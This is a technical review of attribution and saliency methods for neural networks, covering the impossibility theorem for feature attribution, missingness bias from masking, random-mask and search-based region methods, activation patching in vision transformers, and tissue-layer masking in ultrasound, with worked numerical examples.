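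XRAI (Kapishnikov et al., 2019) divides an image into segments and ranks them by the Integrated Gradients credit of the pixels inside. The ranking therefore depends on the segmentation, and it does not show whether a segment's credit comes from that segment alone or from interactions with its neighbours. To find out how the score changes without the top segment, a user still has to remove it and rerun the model.

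### Moving credit around inside a region

Once a region has its total credit, an analyst still has to decide how to divide it among the pixels or time steps inside. Menadjiev and colleagues tried several ways of dividing the same total over time. One gave every time step in the region an equal share. Others concentrated the credit where covering a short window changed the output most, or where the output was most sensitive to small changes.

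They measured faithfulness by how well the credits of the regions (or of their features) matched the model's responses when these were replaced. For localisation, they used the pointing game and the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the brightest time steps coincide with the annotated interval. On synthetic signals with known regions, they obtained:

| Way of spreading the credit | Faithfulness | Area under precision-recall curve | Pointing game |
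|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.620 | 0.634 | 0.525 |
| Occlusion, 1-step window | 0.620 | 0.538 | 0.600 |
| Occlusion, 6-step window | 0.620 | 0.595 | 0.562 |
| Gradient | 0.620 | 0.563 | 0.550 |
| Gradient × input | 0.620 | 0.523 | 0.600 |

Menadjiev and colleagues point out that faithfulness stays constant by design, because the test depends on the regional totals, which none of these methods changes. On real heartbeats with annotated waves, the area under the precision-recall curve ranged from 0.406 to 0.688 for the same totals. A better localisation score can therefore come entirely from shading, without any better evidence about which region mattered. The shadings may still differ in how faithful they are to individual time steps, because the faithfulness test never removed time steps individually.

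The totals depend on what replaces an absent region. GRAIL generates a plausible alternative wave, whereas most rival methods insert something simpler, such as a mean value. When the test used GRAIL's kind of replacement, GRAIL scored 0.828 for faithfulness on heartbeats and the best of twelve rivals scored 0.662. With a simpler replacement, GRAIL scored 0.374 and the best rival 0.517. On synthetic signals, the same change lowered GRAIL's score from 0.872 to −0.184, so its credits were a good guide to the effect of its own kind of replacement but slightly misleading about the simpler kind.

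### The impossibility theorem

Interactions are one reason a map can mislead. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, identify a problem that remains even in models without interactions. They consider a user who has a map for an input $x$ and wants to know how the score behaves when feature $j$ moves slightly, by at most $\delta$ in either direction. The user has two possibilities in mind, such as a score that rises with the feature and one that falls, and has to choose between them using only the map. The theorem rests on four premises:

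1. The attribution method is complete, with the baseline score averaged over the baseline distribution.
2. The method is linear, in the following sense. If the model is a sum of separate functions of its features, each feature gets the credit it would get if its function were the whole model.
3. The class of possible models is rich. It includes models that behave in either of the two ways near $x$ and follow other straight-line pieces farther away. Networks with ReLU units, a standard building block, satisfy this if they are large enough and the two behaviours are themselves piecewise linear.
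4. The baseline puts some probability on values of feature $j$ outside the neighbourhood. A black image usually qualifies, because black is far from the brightness of most pixels of interest.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy the first two premises under mild conditions. Let $h$ be any rule that turns the map $\Phi(f)$ into a probability of choosing the second behaviour. Let $\mathcal{F}_0$ contain the models with the first behaviour and $\mathcal{F}_1$ those with the second. The rule's specificity is its lowest chance of being right on a model in $\mathcal{F}_0$, and its sensitivity is its lowest chance of being right on a model in $\mathcal{F}_1$:

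$$\mathrm{Spec} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_0}\big[1 - h(\Phi(f))\big], \qquad \mathrm{Sens} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_1} h(\Phi(f)).$$

Under the four premises,

$$\mathrm{Spec} \leq 1 - \mathrm{Sens}.$$

A perfect rule would have a specificity and a sensitivity of 1. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, and always choosing the second behaviour gives a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. Both rules ignore the map, and the theorem implies that no rule using the map has a better guarantee.

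The proof constructs two models that share a map but behave differently near $x$. A version with one feature shows how. Let $x = 1$, let the baseline be 0, and join the following points with straight lines:

| Value of the feature | Score of the rising model | Score of the falling model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

With a single feature, completeness fixes the credit at $f(1) - f(0)$, which is 0 for both models. Any rule based on the credit must treat the two models alike, although one score rises around $x = 1$ and the other falls. The general proof adjusts the slope outside the neighbourhood to give the credit any desired value. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because adding up one such function per feature leaves the credits unchanged.

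An appendix extends the theorem to groups of features. For any region and any credits assigned to its pixels, a sufficiently rich class contains a model that produces those credits and has the chosen behaviour near $x$. The formal premise allows up to $2^k$ linear pieces for a region of $k$ pixels, but the functions in the proof are sums of one-pixel functions, so they are much simpler than that number suggests. The result still holds when the credit is summed over the region, because $h$ can be any function of the map.

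### A wrong sign in a simple model

An attribution can have the wrong sign for small changes, even for a simple function. One example is $f(x) = x^2 - x$ at $x = 1$, with a baseline distribution whose mean is 0 and whose mean square is 0.6. Here $f(1) = 0$ and the average baseline score is $0.6 - 0 = 0.6$, so any complete method gives the feature a credit of $-0.6$. But the slope at $x = 1$ is $2x - 1 = 1$, and raising $x$ to 1.1 raises the score to 0.11. A loan applicant who read the negative credit as advice to lower $x$ slightly would lower the score.

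However, the credit of $-0.6$ does correctly measure how much the present value of $x$ lowers the score relative to the baseline. Replacing $x$ with a random draw from the baseline raises the score from 0 to 0.6 on average.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ask how often the sign is wrong in a family of such models, $f(x) = ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They conclude that at $x = 1$ it is wrong for 25% to 50% of the models if the baseline mean of $X^n$ is between 0.5 and 1. With $n = 2$ and the baseline above, the sign is wrong whenever $a$ is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time.

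Their proof also assumes that the baseline has a mean of 0, a condition missing from the formal statement. If the baseline is instead the single value 0.775, its mean square is still 0.6, but the sign is wrong only when $a$ is between 0.5 and about 0.56, which happens about 2% of the time. So the frequency of errors can vary widely with the baseline, even when the worst-case limit is the same.

### Tests on trained networks

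Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on eight datasets to find out whether training avoids the problem. Five were tables on subjects such as wine, credit approval and the age of abalone. The other three were the image collections MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and computed maps for 20 test examples per network. On the image datasets, they treated individual pixels as features and sampled ten pixels for each test.

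They used the maps for two tasks. In *recourse*, the user has to decide whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the score. In *spurious feature identification*, the user has to decide whether the score is sensitive to a feature that should be irrelevant, such as a watermark on an X-ray. To find the correct answers, the researchers made 20 altered copies of the example, moving one feature up or down by as much as 10% of its range. For the second task, a feature counted as influential if the score varied more than it did for 80% of the perturbations they sampled.

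For recourse, they then predicted the answers from the sign and size of the credit, and for spurious features, from its size alone. They plotted the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms at 40 thresholds. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad (an average of gradients over noisy copies) and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was near chance. The results were similar when the researchers varied the size of the changes between 1% and 50% of the feature's range.

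These results show that the failures also occur outside specially constructed functions. They are weaker evidence about image regions, because no test changed a group of pixels together. One pixel may have so little effect on an image classifier that the direction of that effect is hard for any method to predict. The SHAP software also blocked out groups of pixels in images, which may have disadvantaged it in a test on single pixels.

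### What the theorem covers

The theorem's specificity and sensitivity are worst cases over all models in the class. A rule could work for nearly every network people train and still have no guarantee, because two models with the same map but different behaviour are enough to rule one out. Completeness and linearity therefore do not by themselves justify trusting a method's maps. Maps could still be informative about a narrower set of models, and for linear models the common methods recover the behaviour exactly.

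The theorem concerns small changes to a feature, which matters even more for claims about regions because replacing a region with the baseline is usually a large change. The models in the proof are additive, so each feature's credit equals the effect of deleting that feature, and a region's total credit equals the effect of deleting the region. In the table of rising and falling models, the credit of 0 correctly predicts that moving the feature to its baseline value leaves the score unchanged.

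The theorem therefore does not address an analyst's claim that "the score would have been lower if the shadow had been greyed out." Interactions can make that claim wrong, as in the exclusive-or model. The theorem does address the claim that "a slightly denser shadow would have raised the score," which can be wrong even when the model has no interactions.

The theorem does not cover one of the examples that Bilodeau and colleagues use to motivate their work. In a study of clinical trials, other researchers had taken Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the results. Dropping a criterion is an on-or-off change, whereas the theorem assumes features that vary continuously, or at least take more than a few values. The inference is still unsafe because criteria can interact, so one criterion's effects may cancel across different combinations of the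 others.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model as many times as needed to answer it. They consider a ten-pixel watermark and a network whose score can change no faster than its input. They estimate that about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether changing the pixel values by 5% could change the output by more than 1%, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. The test needs this many runs because it covers every combination of small changes to the ten pixels, and the number grows exponentially with the size of the region. Measuring the effect of deleting the watermark, given a fixed baseline image, takes two runs, one with the watermark and one without, because it involves a single specified change.

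### Later results

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a related conclusion with a different argument in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They take all the models in a class that give the observed prediction at $x$, then keep only those that also have the observed explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex than the original one, meaning it is less able to fit random labels.

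By this standard, SHAP explanations are uninformative about decision trees in general but informative about shallow ones. Gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general but informative about those with small slopes and little curvature. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that gradients reliably detect sensitivity to sufficiently small changes, but how small depends on how sharply the model curves, which users seldom know. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers either disclose such properties of the model or certify that an explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood of the input.

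Their standard is demanding for someone with a single question about a region. A deletion test gives the model's output for only one more input, so by that standard it would probably be uninformative about a flexible class of models. But it does show whether that particular replacement lowers that score.

Some researchers responded to the theorem by giving up its premises. *Prospector Heads* (2024) describes an attribution method designed to be neither complete nor linear, and cites the impossibility result as a main motivation. The theorem therefore does not apply to this method, but showing that the resulting credits are reliable requires separate evidence.

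A newer impossibility result concerns different models trained on the same data. According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are strongly correlated. The proof starts from the fact that equally good models can rely on different features. It was checked with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical reasoning, but that check cannot show that the assumptions fit a particular network. The result is a reason not to treat one network's ranking as a fact about the data, but it is still possible to measure what a region does in that network.

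*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) proves that a user can safely drop a feature if its SHAP values, aggregated over many inputs, are close to zero. The inputs must come from an extended distribution in which the features vary independently, so that they include combinations absent from the original data. Aggregating over these inputs reveals the cancellation in the exclusive-or model, where a region's credit against a blank baseline is zero for the image with both regions but not for an image with only one. Because the guarantee requires many heatmaps, a dark region on a single patient's map is not enough to conclude that the model ignores that part of the X-ray.

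## Removing a region or transplanting its activations

A more direct test is to remove that part of the X-ray and run the model again. But most image networks need a value at every pixel, so the analyst has to replace the region with something. The deletion effect $f(x) - f(x_{R \leftarrow x'})$ is undefined until the analyst chooses the replacement $x'$, and that choice can change the effect's sign.

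### What to put in the region's place

Suppose a network scores how unusual a lung looks. Let $v$ be the lung's brightness, from 0 for black to 1 for white, with 0.5 as the typical value, and let the score be $f = 2|v - 0.5|$. A patient whose lung has a uniform brightness of 0.9 gets a score of 0.8. Five ways of replacing the lung give five deletion effects:

| Replacement | New brightness | New score | Deletion effect |
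|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Mean colour | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Blur within the lung | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Samples from other X-rays | Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | 0.5 on average | 0.3 |
| Inpainting based on the other, equally cloudy lung | 0.85 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

All five numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The number for black measures the effect of covering the lung with a black patch. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) points out that black is an arbitrary choice when only part of the image is black or the network has bias terms. Analysts often treat it as neutral because inputs near zero contribute little in a simple model. Black also has a meaning on an X-ray, where air looks dark, and the network in the example scores a black lung as even more unusual than the patient's.

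Filling the lung with the mean colour shows how the score would change if the lung had average brightness and no texture. However, a flat grey patch with sharp edges may be as unlike the network's training images as a black one. Blurring removes fine detail but keeps overall brightness and large shapes, so it is useful for testing the effect of detail but can leave other evidence in place. Jain and colleagues blurred entire ImageNet photographs and could still roughly tell what many of them showed.

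Averaging the score over replacements sampled from other images compares this lung with the lungs in the data. Each sample is realistic by itself but may not fit the rest of the picture, as when a child's lung is placed in an adult's chest. Inpainting avoids such mismatches by using a generative model to fill the hole to suit its surroundings. It measures the effect of whatever the surroundings did not predict. If the other lung is cloudy, the generative model may fill in another cloudy lung, which restores the evidence. The deletion effect is then small even if the network relies heavily on the lung.

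With a vision transformer, the analyst can also drop the region's tokens and let the others keep their original positions, because attention works with any number of tokens. This shows what the model computes from the remaining patches alone. The analyst has to drop the tokens before the first attention layer, because that layer mixes their information into the other tokens. Few regions follow the patch grid exactly, so Jain and colleagues dropped every token that a region touched, which removed slightly more than the region itself.

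A mask's outline can also reveal what it hides. If a black mask follows the edge of a bird exactly, the network may recognise the bird from its silhouette. Dropping tokens reveals a coarser outline, made of whole patches, because the positions of the remaining tokens show which patches are missing.

### Missingness bias

Jain and colleagues use the term *missingness bias* for errors that a model makes because of the replacement, not because it lost the information in the region. They compared a ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 26 million parameters, with ViT-S, a vision transformer with 22 million. They divided 10,000 ImageNet images into 196 square patches each and removed patches step by step, blacking them out for the ResNet and dropping their tokens for the transformer.

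In one example, when parts of a flatworm photograph were removed, the ResNet classified it as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. The transformer classified it as a flatworm or, in one case, a sea slug. Across the dataset, with half the patches black, the ResNet's predictions shifted towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, while the transformer's stayed spread almost evenly over the classes.

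By the time 49 of the 196 patches were black, the ResNet's new answers were largely unrelated to its original ones, as measured by distance in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Its answers also changed quickly when the researchers blacked out the least salient patches first, though these should have mattered little. The researchers ranked the patches using a saliency map of the ResNet, which is only a rough guide to relevance, but a random order led to the same conclusion.

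Filling with the mean colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel gave similar results and did not solve the problem. Blur reduced the bias without eliminating it, and part of that reduction may come from the evidence that blur leaves behind. Larger patches also reduced the bias.

Dropping tokens explained only part of the transformer's advantage. When Jain and colleagues blacked out its patches instead, it still showed much less bias than the ResNet, and dropping the tokens improved the result further. A stable score after dropping tokens therefore doesn't mean that the same procedure would stabilise every model.

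The bias also affects attribution maps. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight replacement colours and compared the most important patches for all 28 pairs of colours. The ResNet's maps agreed little more than random maps did. Maps for the transformer with dropped tokens agreed perfectly, but only because the calculation didn't use a replacement colour.

A stronger test compared four LIME maps for each network: its own, one from a second copy trained from a different random start, one from the other architecture, and a random one. The researchers removed the patches each map ranked highest and counted how often the network's answer changed. On the ResNet, the answer changed at about the same rate for all four maps, so the test could not distinguish a real explanation from a random one. On the transformer, the answer changed most often with its own map, followed by the second copy's, while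 the other two had little effect. Retraining the ResNet on images with missing patches made its maps distinguishable too, but the retrained network is a different model.

Later papers disagree about how much dropping tokens reduces missingness bias. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) claims that dropping tokens avoids the bias altogether, and shows masked images that transformers classify correctly but a ResNet-50 does not. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) blocked attention to the missing patches, which has the same effect as dropping them, and found a much smaller benefit on medical images.

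To measure the bias, Sridhar and colleagues used a quantity from Jain and colleagues' work. Let $P_{\text{clean}}(c)$ be the share of complete images that the model assigns to class $c$, and $P_{\text{masked}}(c)$ the share after random removal. The bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two,

$$B = \sum_c P_{\text{masked}}(c)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{masked}}(c)}{P_{\text{clean}}(c)}.$$

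If a model labels half of all brain scans "healthy" when they are complete and 90% when patches are missing, $B$ is about 0.37. On one of three medical image datasets, $B$ was 0.170 when missing patches were filled with black, 0.150 when attention to them was blocked, and 0.097 when they were filled with the mean colour. Built-in support for missing values can increase $B$. On one dataset of tabular records, it raised $B$ from 0.102 to 0.213 for XGBoost, a model made of decision trees.

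Sridhar and colleagues propose a lightweight correction called MCal. It leaves the network unchanged and transforms its logits $z$ into $Wz + b$, where $W$ and $b$ are fitted so that the prediction for a masked image matches the network's prediction for the complete one. With two classes, $W$ and $b$ contain only six numbers in total for each masking rate. On the image dataset above, MCal lowered $B$ to 0.0088.

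A low $B$ does not guarantee trustworthy deletion effects, because $B$ depends only on the overall share of each class. If masking flipped every prediction between "tumour" and "healthy" in a balanced dataset, $B$ would be zero. A high $B$ can also be reasonable, since "healthy" is a sensible answer when a mask covers the tumour. MCal trains the output to be "tumour" anyway, so it may remove part of the effect that a deletion test is supposed to measure.

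Some of the shift is clearly an artefact of masking. In one brain scan, masking irrelevant patches changed the answer from "tumour" to "healthy" while the tumour was still visible. A simple control is to place a mask of the same size and shape on an irrelevant part of the image. If that lowers the score as much as masking the lesion does, the drop from masking the lesion is not evidence that the lesion mattered.

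### How random masks credit the wrong neighbours

Testing one region by deletion is simple once the replacement is chosen, but harder when nobody knows in advance which region to test. RISE handles this by averaging over thousands of random masks, but the masks can give credit to irrelevant regions. Sakowicz (2022), in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, traces an effect called "saliency misattribution" to this random sampling.

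The toy X-ray shows one way it can happen. Patch $D$ has no effect on the score, and RISE gave it 0.45, the lowest value of the four. That calculation assumed that each patch was visible or hidden independently. But RISE's masks are smooth, so neighbouring pixels tend to appear together. Suppose $D$ lies next to $A$, and 75% of the masks that show $D$ also show $A$. The average score with $D$ visible becomes

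$$0.1 + 0.3(0.75) + 0.2(0.5) + 0.2(0.75)(0.5) + 0.1(0.5) = 0.55.$$

Patch $C$, which raises the score, still gets 0.50, so the useless patch $D$ now ranks above it. Using more masks would make the estimates more precise but wouldn't correct the ranking. Subtracting the average score with the patch hidden doesn't correct it either, since $D$ then gets 0.20 and $C$ gets 0.10. Deleting only $D$ reveals the error, because the score stays at 0.9.

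Chance adds another error when there are few masks. Even with independent patches, the RISE estimate for $D$ has a standard error of about 0.06 after 100 masks, more than $C$'s true lead of 0.05, and about 0.01 after 4,000. Real images have many more patches to distinguish. Sakowicz found that grids finer than about 12 by 12 produced noisy maps unless the number of masks exceeded 10,000. Small visible pieces also rarely show a whole feature, so a network that needs all of an object's head may seldom receive it.

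Sakowicz replaced the square cells with irregular polygons. This modestly improved insertion and deletion scores, but improved pointing game scores only when the cells were large. Smooth masks still cover neighbouring pixels to a similar degree, whatever the shape of the cells.

### Searching over sets of regions

Another approach is to search for a small set of regions that accounts for the output. Testing every possible set is impractical. An image divided into 64 regions, for example, has about 4.4 billion sets of eight, and each one needs at least one run of the model.

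EAGLE uses greedy selection, which adds one region at a time and tries every remaining region at each step. It tests each candidate set for sufficiency and necessity, which takes two model runs. Choosing eight of 64 regions therefore takes 968 runs, and ranking all 64 takes 4,160.

The greedy approach can miss regions that work only in combination. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs on grass. A network's score rises by 0.9 if both the ear and the muzzle of at least one dog are visible, and by 0.1 if the grass is visible, so the full image scores 1.0. Showing a single ear or muzzle adds nothing, and removing one changes nothing because the other dog is still intact. The greedy search therefore chooses the grass first. If it can choose only two regions, it ends with the grass and one ear or muzzle, for a score of 0.1, although an ear and muzzle from the same dog would have scored 0.9.

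*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes two ways around this. *CoPAIR* merges small regions into coarser groups, tests the groups alone and in pairs, and uses the best candidates to start a finer search. It could find the ear and muzzle because it tests them together. But a coarse group may also include parts of the image that add nothing.

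*TRACE* searches directly for sets of exactly $k$ small regions. It draws many sets at random, runs the model on each and keeps the best. It then makes regions from the best sets more likely to be drawn, and repeats. In the dog example, a few early samples would contain a matching ear and muzzle by luck, and later samples would contain them more often. The result can serve as the explanation by itself or as the starting point for a greedy ranking.

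Gu and colleagues tested these methods on three image classifiers and two multimodal language models. They report that searches started this way gave the best insertion and deletion results for the classifiers, even counting the model runs used for the start. They also used TRACE to correct wrong answers on RePOPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in an image. The masks corrected 94.44% of the errors in one experiment and 96.00% in another. As with EAGLE's corrections, these rates do not prove that the selected regions caused the original mistakes.

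The amount of computation saved depends on the size of the problem. CoPAIR's initial computation grows with the square of the number of coarse groups, and TRACE's with the number of sampling rounds times the number of masks per round. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that this computation can dominate when there are few regions. TRACE's answer also varies slightly between runs, and the user has to choose the number of regions, $k$, beforehand. TRACE then returns $k$ regions even if fewer would be enough.

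Better search also makes the choice of replacement more important. A program that tries thousands of masks may find one that scores high because its outline happens to look like the object. Sakowicz notes that Extremal Perturbations, an earlier method that optimises masks, resembles an adversarial attack and therefore needs a penalty against meaningless patterns. Rerunning the chosen set with a different replacement is a check that adds only a few runs to a search that has already used hundreds.

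### Transplanting activations instead of pixels

In the examples so far, the analyst changes the input. In *activation patching*, the analyst instead runs the model on two inputs and copies selected activations, the numbers computed inside the network, from one run into the other. Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, use this method to build attribution maps for vision transformers. They argue that a patch of pixels shown alone in a blank image cannot play the role it had in the full picture, and that deleting one patch may have little effect when other patches contain the same evidence.

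Their method, CAAP, works as follows for a network with $L$ layers:

1. Run the network on the image $x$ and store the activations of every token in every layer.
2. Do the same for a blank white image $x_0$.
3. Choose a patch $i$ and let $S(i)$ be that patch with its eight neighbours, or fewer at the edge of the image.
4. In the blank image's run, replace the activations at the positions in $S(i)$ with those from the real image, in all layers from the first to number $\lceil 2L/3 \rceil$. For a 24-layer network, these are the first 16 layers. The other patch tokens keep their blank values.
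5. Let the class token gather information from this mixture, run the remaining layers, and read the score of the chosen class. This score is the credit for patch $i$.
6. Repeat for every patch.

In symbols, step 4 sets the activation $h_j^l$ of token $j$ in layer $l$ to

$$h_j^l = \begin{cases} h_j^l(x) & \text{if } j \in S(i),\\ h_j^l(x_0) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Doing this literally takes one run per patch. Izadi and colleagues avoid most of those runs by giving each patch its own copy of the class token. Each copy can attend only to its own mixture of real and blank tokens, so a single additional pass computes the entire map.

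They stop after two thirds of the layers because tokens increasingly attend to other tokens from the same object in the early layers, but attend more to the background in later layers. Stopping there gave close to the best results on all four large transformers they tested.

The main measure was the insertion score minus the deletion score, in percentage points, so higher is better. The table compares CAAP with the best of nine rival methods and with a simpler test in which the researchers put the same block of patches into a blank image as pixels:

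| Model | CAAP | Best rival | Pixels inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 30.75 | 22.79 (ViT-CX) | 13.88 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 41.52 | 30.97 (Libra IxG+) | 31.47 |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 36.98 | 28.51 (ViT-CX) | 29.62 |
| DeiT3-L/16 | 33.28 | 35.77 (Libra IxG+) | 31.17 |

CAAP won clearly on three models but lost on DeiT3 to Libra IxG+, a gradient method that corrects imbalances in how gradients flow through a transformer. It also lost narrowly to that method on ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult images, 20.33 to 20.74.

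The last column is the difference between the paper's insertion and deletion scores for inserted pixels. The paper reports lower figures for that difference, from 10.63 to 22.16. If the insertion and deletion scores are right, inserting pixels was already slightly better than every rival method on CLIP and DINOv2, and CAAP's advantage over it on DeiT3 was about 2 points instead of 11.

CAAP was much less sensitive to the choice of blank image than the ResNet was to the colour of its masks. Its insertion and deletion scores were similar whether the blank image was black, white, the mean colour or either of two kinds of noise. On four convolutional networks, though, CAAP beat simple pixel deletion by only 0.2 to 2.2 points.

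### What a transplanted patch can show

Izadi and colleagues say that the map reflects the causal effect of the "patch-associated internal representations" on the prediction. This is accurate for activations, because the method changes them and records the result. But the patch's pixels may not have had the same effect, because the layers before layer 16 may have repeatedly mixed information from other patches into its token.

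Consider a network with two patches, sky and aeroplane. Let their pixel values be $s = 0$ and $p = 1$, with 0 as the blank value for both. An attention layer computes the tokens

$$t_s = s + 0.8p, \qquad t_p = p,$$

and the class score is $t_s + t_p$, which is 1.8 for the full image. For simplicity, each transplant here involves one token without its neighbours:

| Patch | Effect of inserting its pixels | Effect of deleting its pixels | Effect of transplanting its token |
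|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Aeroplane | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

The sky's token raises the score by 0.8, but all of that increase comes from the aeroplane. Someone who reads the map as showing the influence of pixels would wrongly credit the sky and underrate the aeroplane, which supplied all the evidence.

An analyst can test whether the sky token's effect depends on the sky's own pixels by blanking those pixels in the source image, recomputing the activations and transplanting the new token. In this example, the effect is still 0.8, so the information came from elsewhere. If the effect had dropped to zero, it would have depended on the sky's pixels. The test takes an extra run per patch, so it makes most sense for patches that someone wants to make a claim about.

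Because the block covers nine patches, an unimportant patch beside an important one also gets credit for much of its neighbour's effect, as $D$ did with random masks. Izadi and colleagues found that transplanting a single patch gave the worst results of the four arrangements they tried, so users cannot simply shrink the block to avoid this.

CAAP's good results on insertion and deletion show that its ranking is useful for pixels too, since those tests remove and restore pixels. The results support the order of the patches as a whole, but not the exact contribution the map gives for any particular patch. On localisation, the highest point on CAAP's map fell on the object in 73% of images for ViT-L/16, compared with 53% for the next best method. Mixing could partly explain this, because tokens from the same object share information in the early layers, so a patch on a dog's back may get credit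 for evidence from its face.

Finally, each score measures the effect of one block of patches in an otherwise blank context. Izadi and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not fully capture interactions between patches. A large effect is therefore evidence about whether the block is sufficient in that context, not whether it is necessary in the complete image.

### Masking tissue layers in ultrasound

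In medicine, anatomy often supplies the regions, so researchers don't need to search for them. In *LAYER*, Zeng, Perti and colleagues (2025) studied which tissues a network relied on to detect myofascial pain, a common form of lower back pain that involves muscle and the connective tissue around it. They took three-dimensional ultrasound scans of 113 people, 72 with chronic back pain and 41 without. A segmentation network divided each of the 2,613 scans into six layers: skin, superficial fat, a superficial membrane, deep fat, a deep membrane and muscle. About half of the scans came with a second image showing tissue stiffness.

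For each layer $i$, with a mask $M_i$ that is 1 inside the layer and 0 elsewhere, the researchers set its voxels (three-dimensional pixels) to zero and recorded the absolute change in the logit:

$$SS_i = \big|\operatorname{logit} C(I) - \operatorname{logit} C(I \odot (1 - M_i))\big|.$$

Here $I$ is the scan and $C$ is the predicted probability of pain. In ordinary ultrasound images, the deep membrane had the largest average effect, at 0.420, followed by muscle at 0.279. In the stiffness images, muscle had the largest effect, at 0.625, and the deep membrane had an effect of 0.180. When the network used both images, muscle had an effect of 0.317, and the effects of the other five layers added up to 0.316.

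Dividing by volume changed the ranking of tissues in the ordinary images, putting skin first and muscle last, because muscle takes up so much more of the scan. A surgeon deciding which tissue to examine and an engineer looking for the most informative voxels could reasonably use different rankings.

Zeng and colleagues present the near-tie between 0.317 and 0.316 as a challenge to the usual focus on muscle in back pain. But 0.316 is the sum of the effects of removing five layers separately. Removing them together could have a larger or smaller effect if the layers interact. Even without interactions, the sum can exceed the joint effect because it adds absolute values. If one layer raises the logit by 0.2 and another lowers it by 0.2, their absolute effects sum to 0.4, but deleting both leaves the logit unchanged.

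They did mask pairs of layers together, and summarised the results with an interaction score:

$$\frac{\text{joint effect} - \text{sum of separate effects}}{\text{sum of separate effects}}.$$

If the sum is close to zero, they divide by a small constant instead. They interpret a positive score as synergy and a negative one as redundancy, but the AND and OR models suggest the opposite. In the AND model, deleting one region or both lowers the score by 1, so the interaction score is $(1 - 2)/2 = -0.5$, although each region is useless without the other. In the OR model, deleting one region doesn't change the score and deleting both lowers it by 1, so the interaction score is large and positive, although either region can replace the other. The positive score for muscle and the deep membrane in the stiffness images may therefore mean that the network could rely on either one alone.

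Setting the removed region to zero adds another problem, because a zero in the stiffness images means tissue with no stiffness, unless the researchers rescaled the values first. The mask also follows the boundaries of the layer, so removing a membrane leaves a dark band exactly as thick as the membrane. Zeng and colleagues cite earlier research that linked back pain to thickened membranes. If their network uses thickness, that information remains in the band, and the measured effect of removing the membrane is too small.

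Their validation does not settle these questions. They ranked the layers by LAYER and by three standard attribution methods, then removed and restored whole layers in those orders. LAYER did best, but the test favoured it because its ranking also came from removing whole layers. In another check, the average effect fell from 0.125 to 0.0000845 when they gave the network random weights. This shows that the effects depend on what the network learned, but a network that had learned to respond to dark bands would also pass this check.

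To compare muscle directly with the other tissues, the researchers could mask all five non-muscle layers in one run and muscle in another, and keep the sign of each change. To test whether the masks reveal thickness, they could cover the deep membrane with a band of the same thickness in every scan. These runs would show more reliably what this network uses to predict pain, but finding which tissue causes the pain would still require evidence from patients.

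## Testing region claims when the right answer is known

LAYER did well on a test that removed whole tissue layers, which is also how LAYER computes its scores. Deletion and insertion curves have the same weakness whenever the method being tested works by hiding parts of the input. Suppose a network has learned to associate black squares with crossword puzzles, so that blacking out an empty patch of seabed lowers the score for "flatworm" by 0.3. An occlusion map made with black squares credits the patch with 0.3. A deletion test with black pixels then seems to confirm the map because it repeats the same measurement and the score falls again.

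The map correctly shows only that a black square there would lower the score. Concluding that the network used the seabed as evidence of a flatworm would be an error. This test cannot reveal that error, but repeating the test with something other than a black square might.

### What ordinary scores leave open

A good insertion or deletion score also means little without a comparison. In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) tested attribution for video classifiers and included, as a control, a map that always highlights the centre of the frame and never uses the network. On one collection of short clips, the centre map's insertion score minus its deletion score was 0.101 when they ranked positions within frames, compared with 0.205 for Integrated Gradients and −0.031 for a random map. The centre map therefore covered more than half the distance between the random map and Integrated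 Gradients, presumably because people film things in the middle of the picture. On a collection of instructional videos, it scored only 0.009, so the control has to be run on the same data as the method.

Averages hide failures on single inputs. In *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, Kechyn (2026) masked a sales forecaster's inputs either in order of attribution or in random order. Across 30 products and stores, masking by attribution changed the forecast by 0.217 more on average (standard deviation 0.24). If these differences are roughly normally distributed, random order did better in almost one case in five. Kechyn warns against assuming that the method explains every forecast equally well. The paper also proposes crediting whole groups of inputs, such as the recent trend, but its test ranked single positions and used a random sample needed only for SHAP. The test therefore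 appears to have evaluated a SHAP map and not the group credits.

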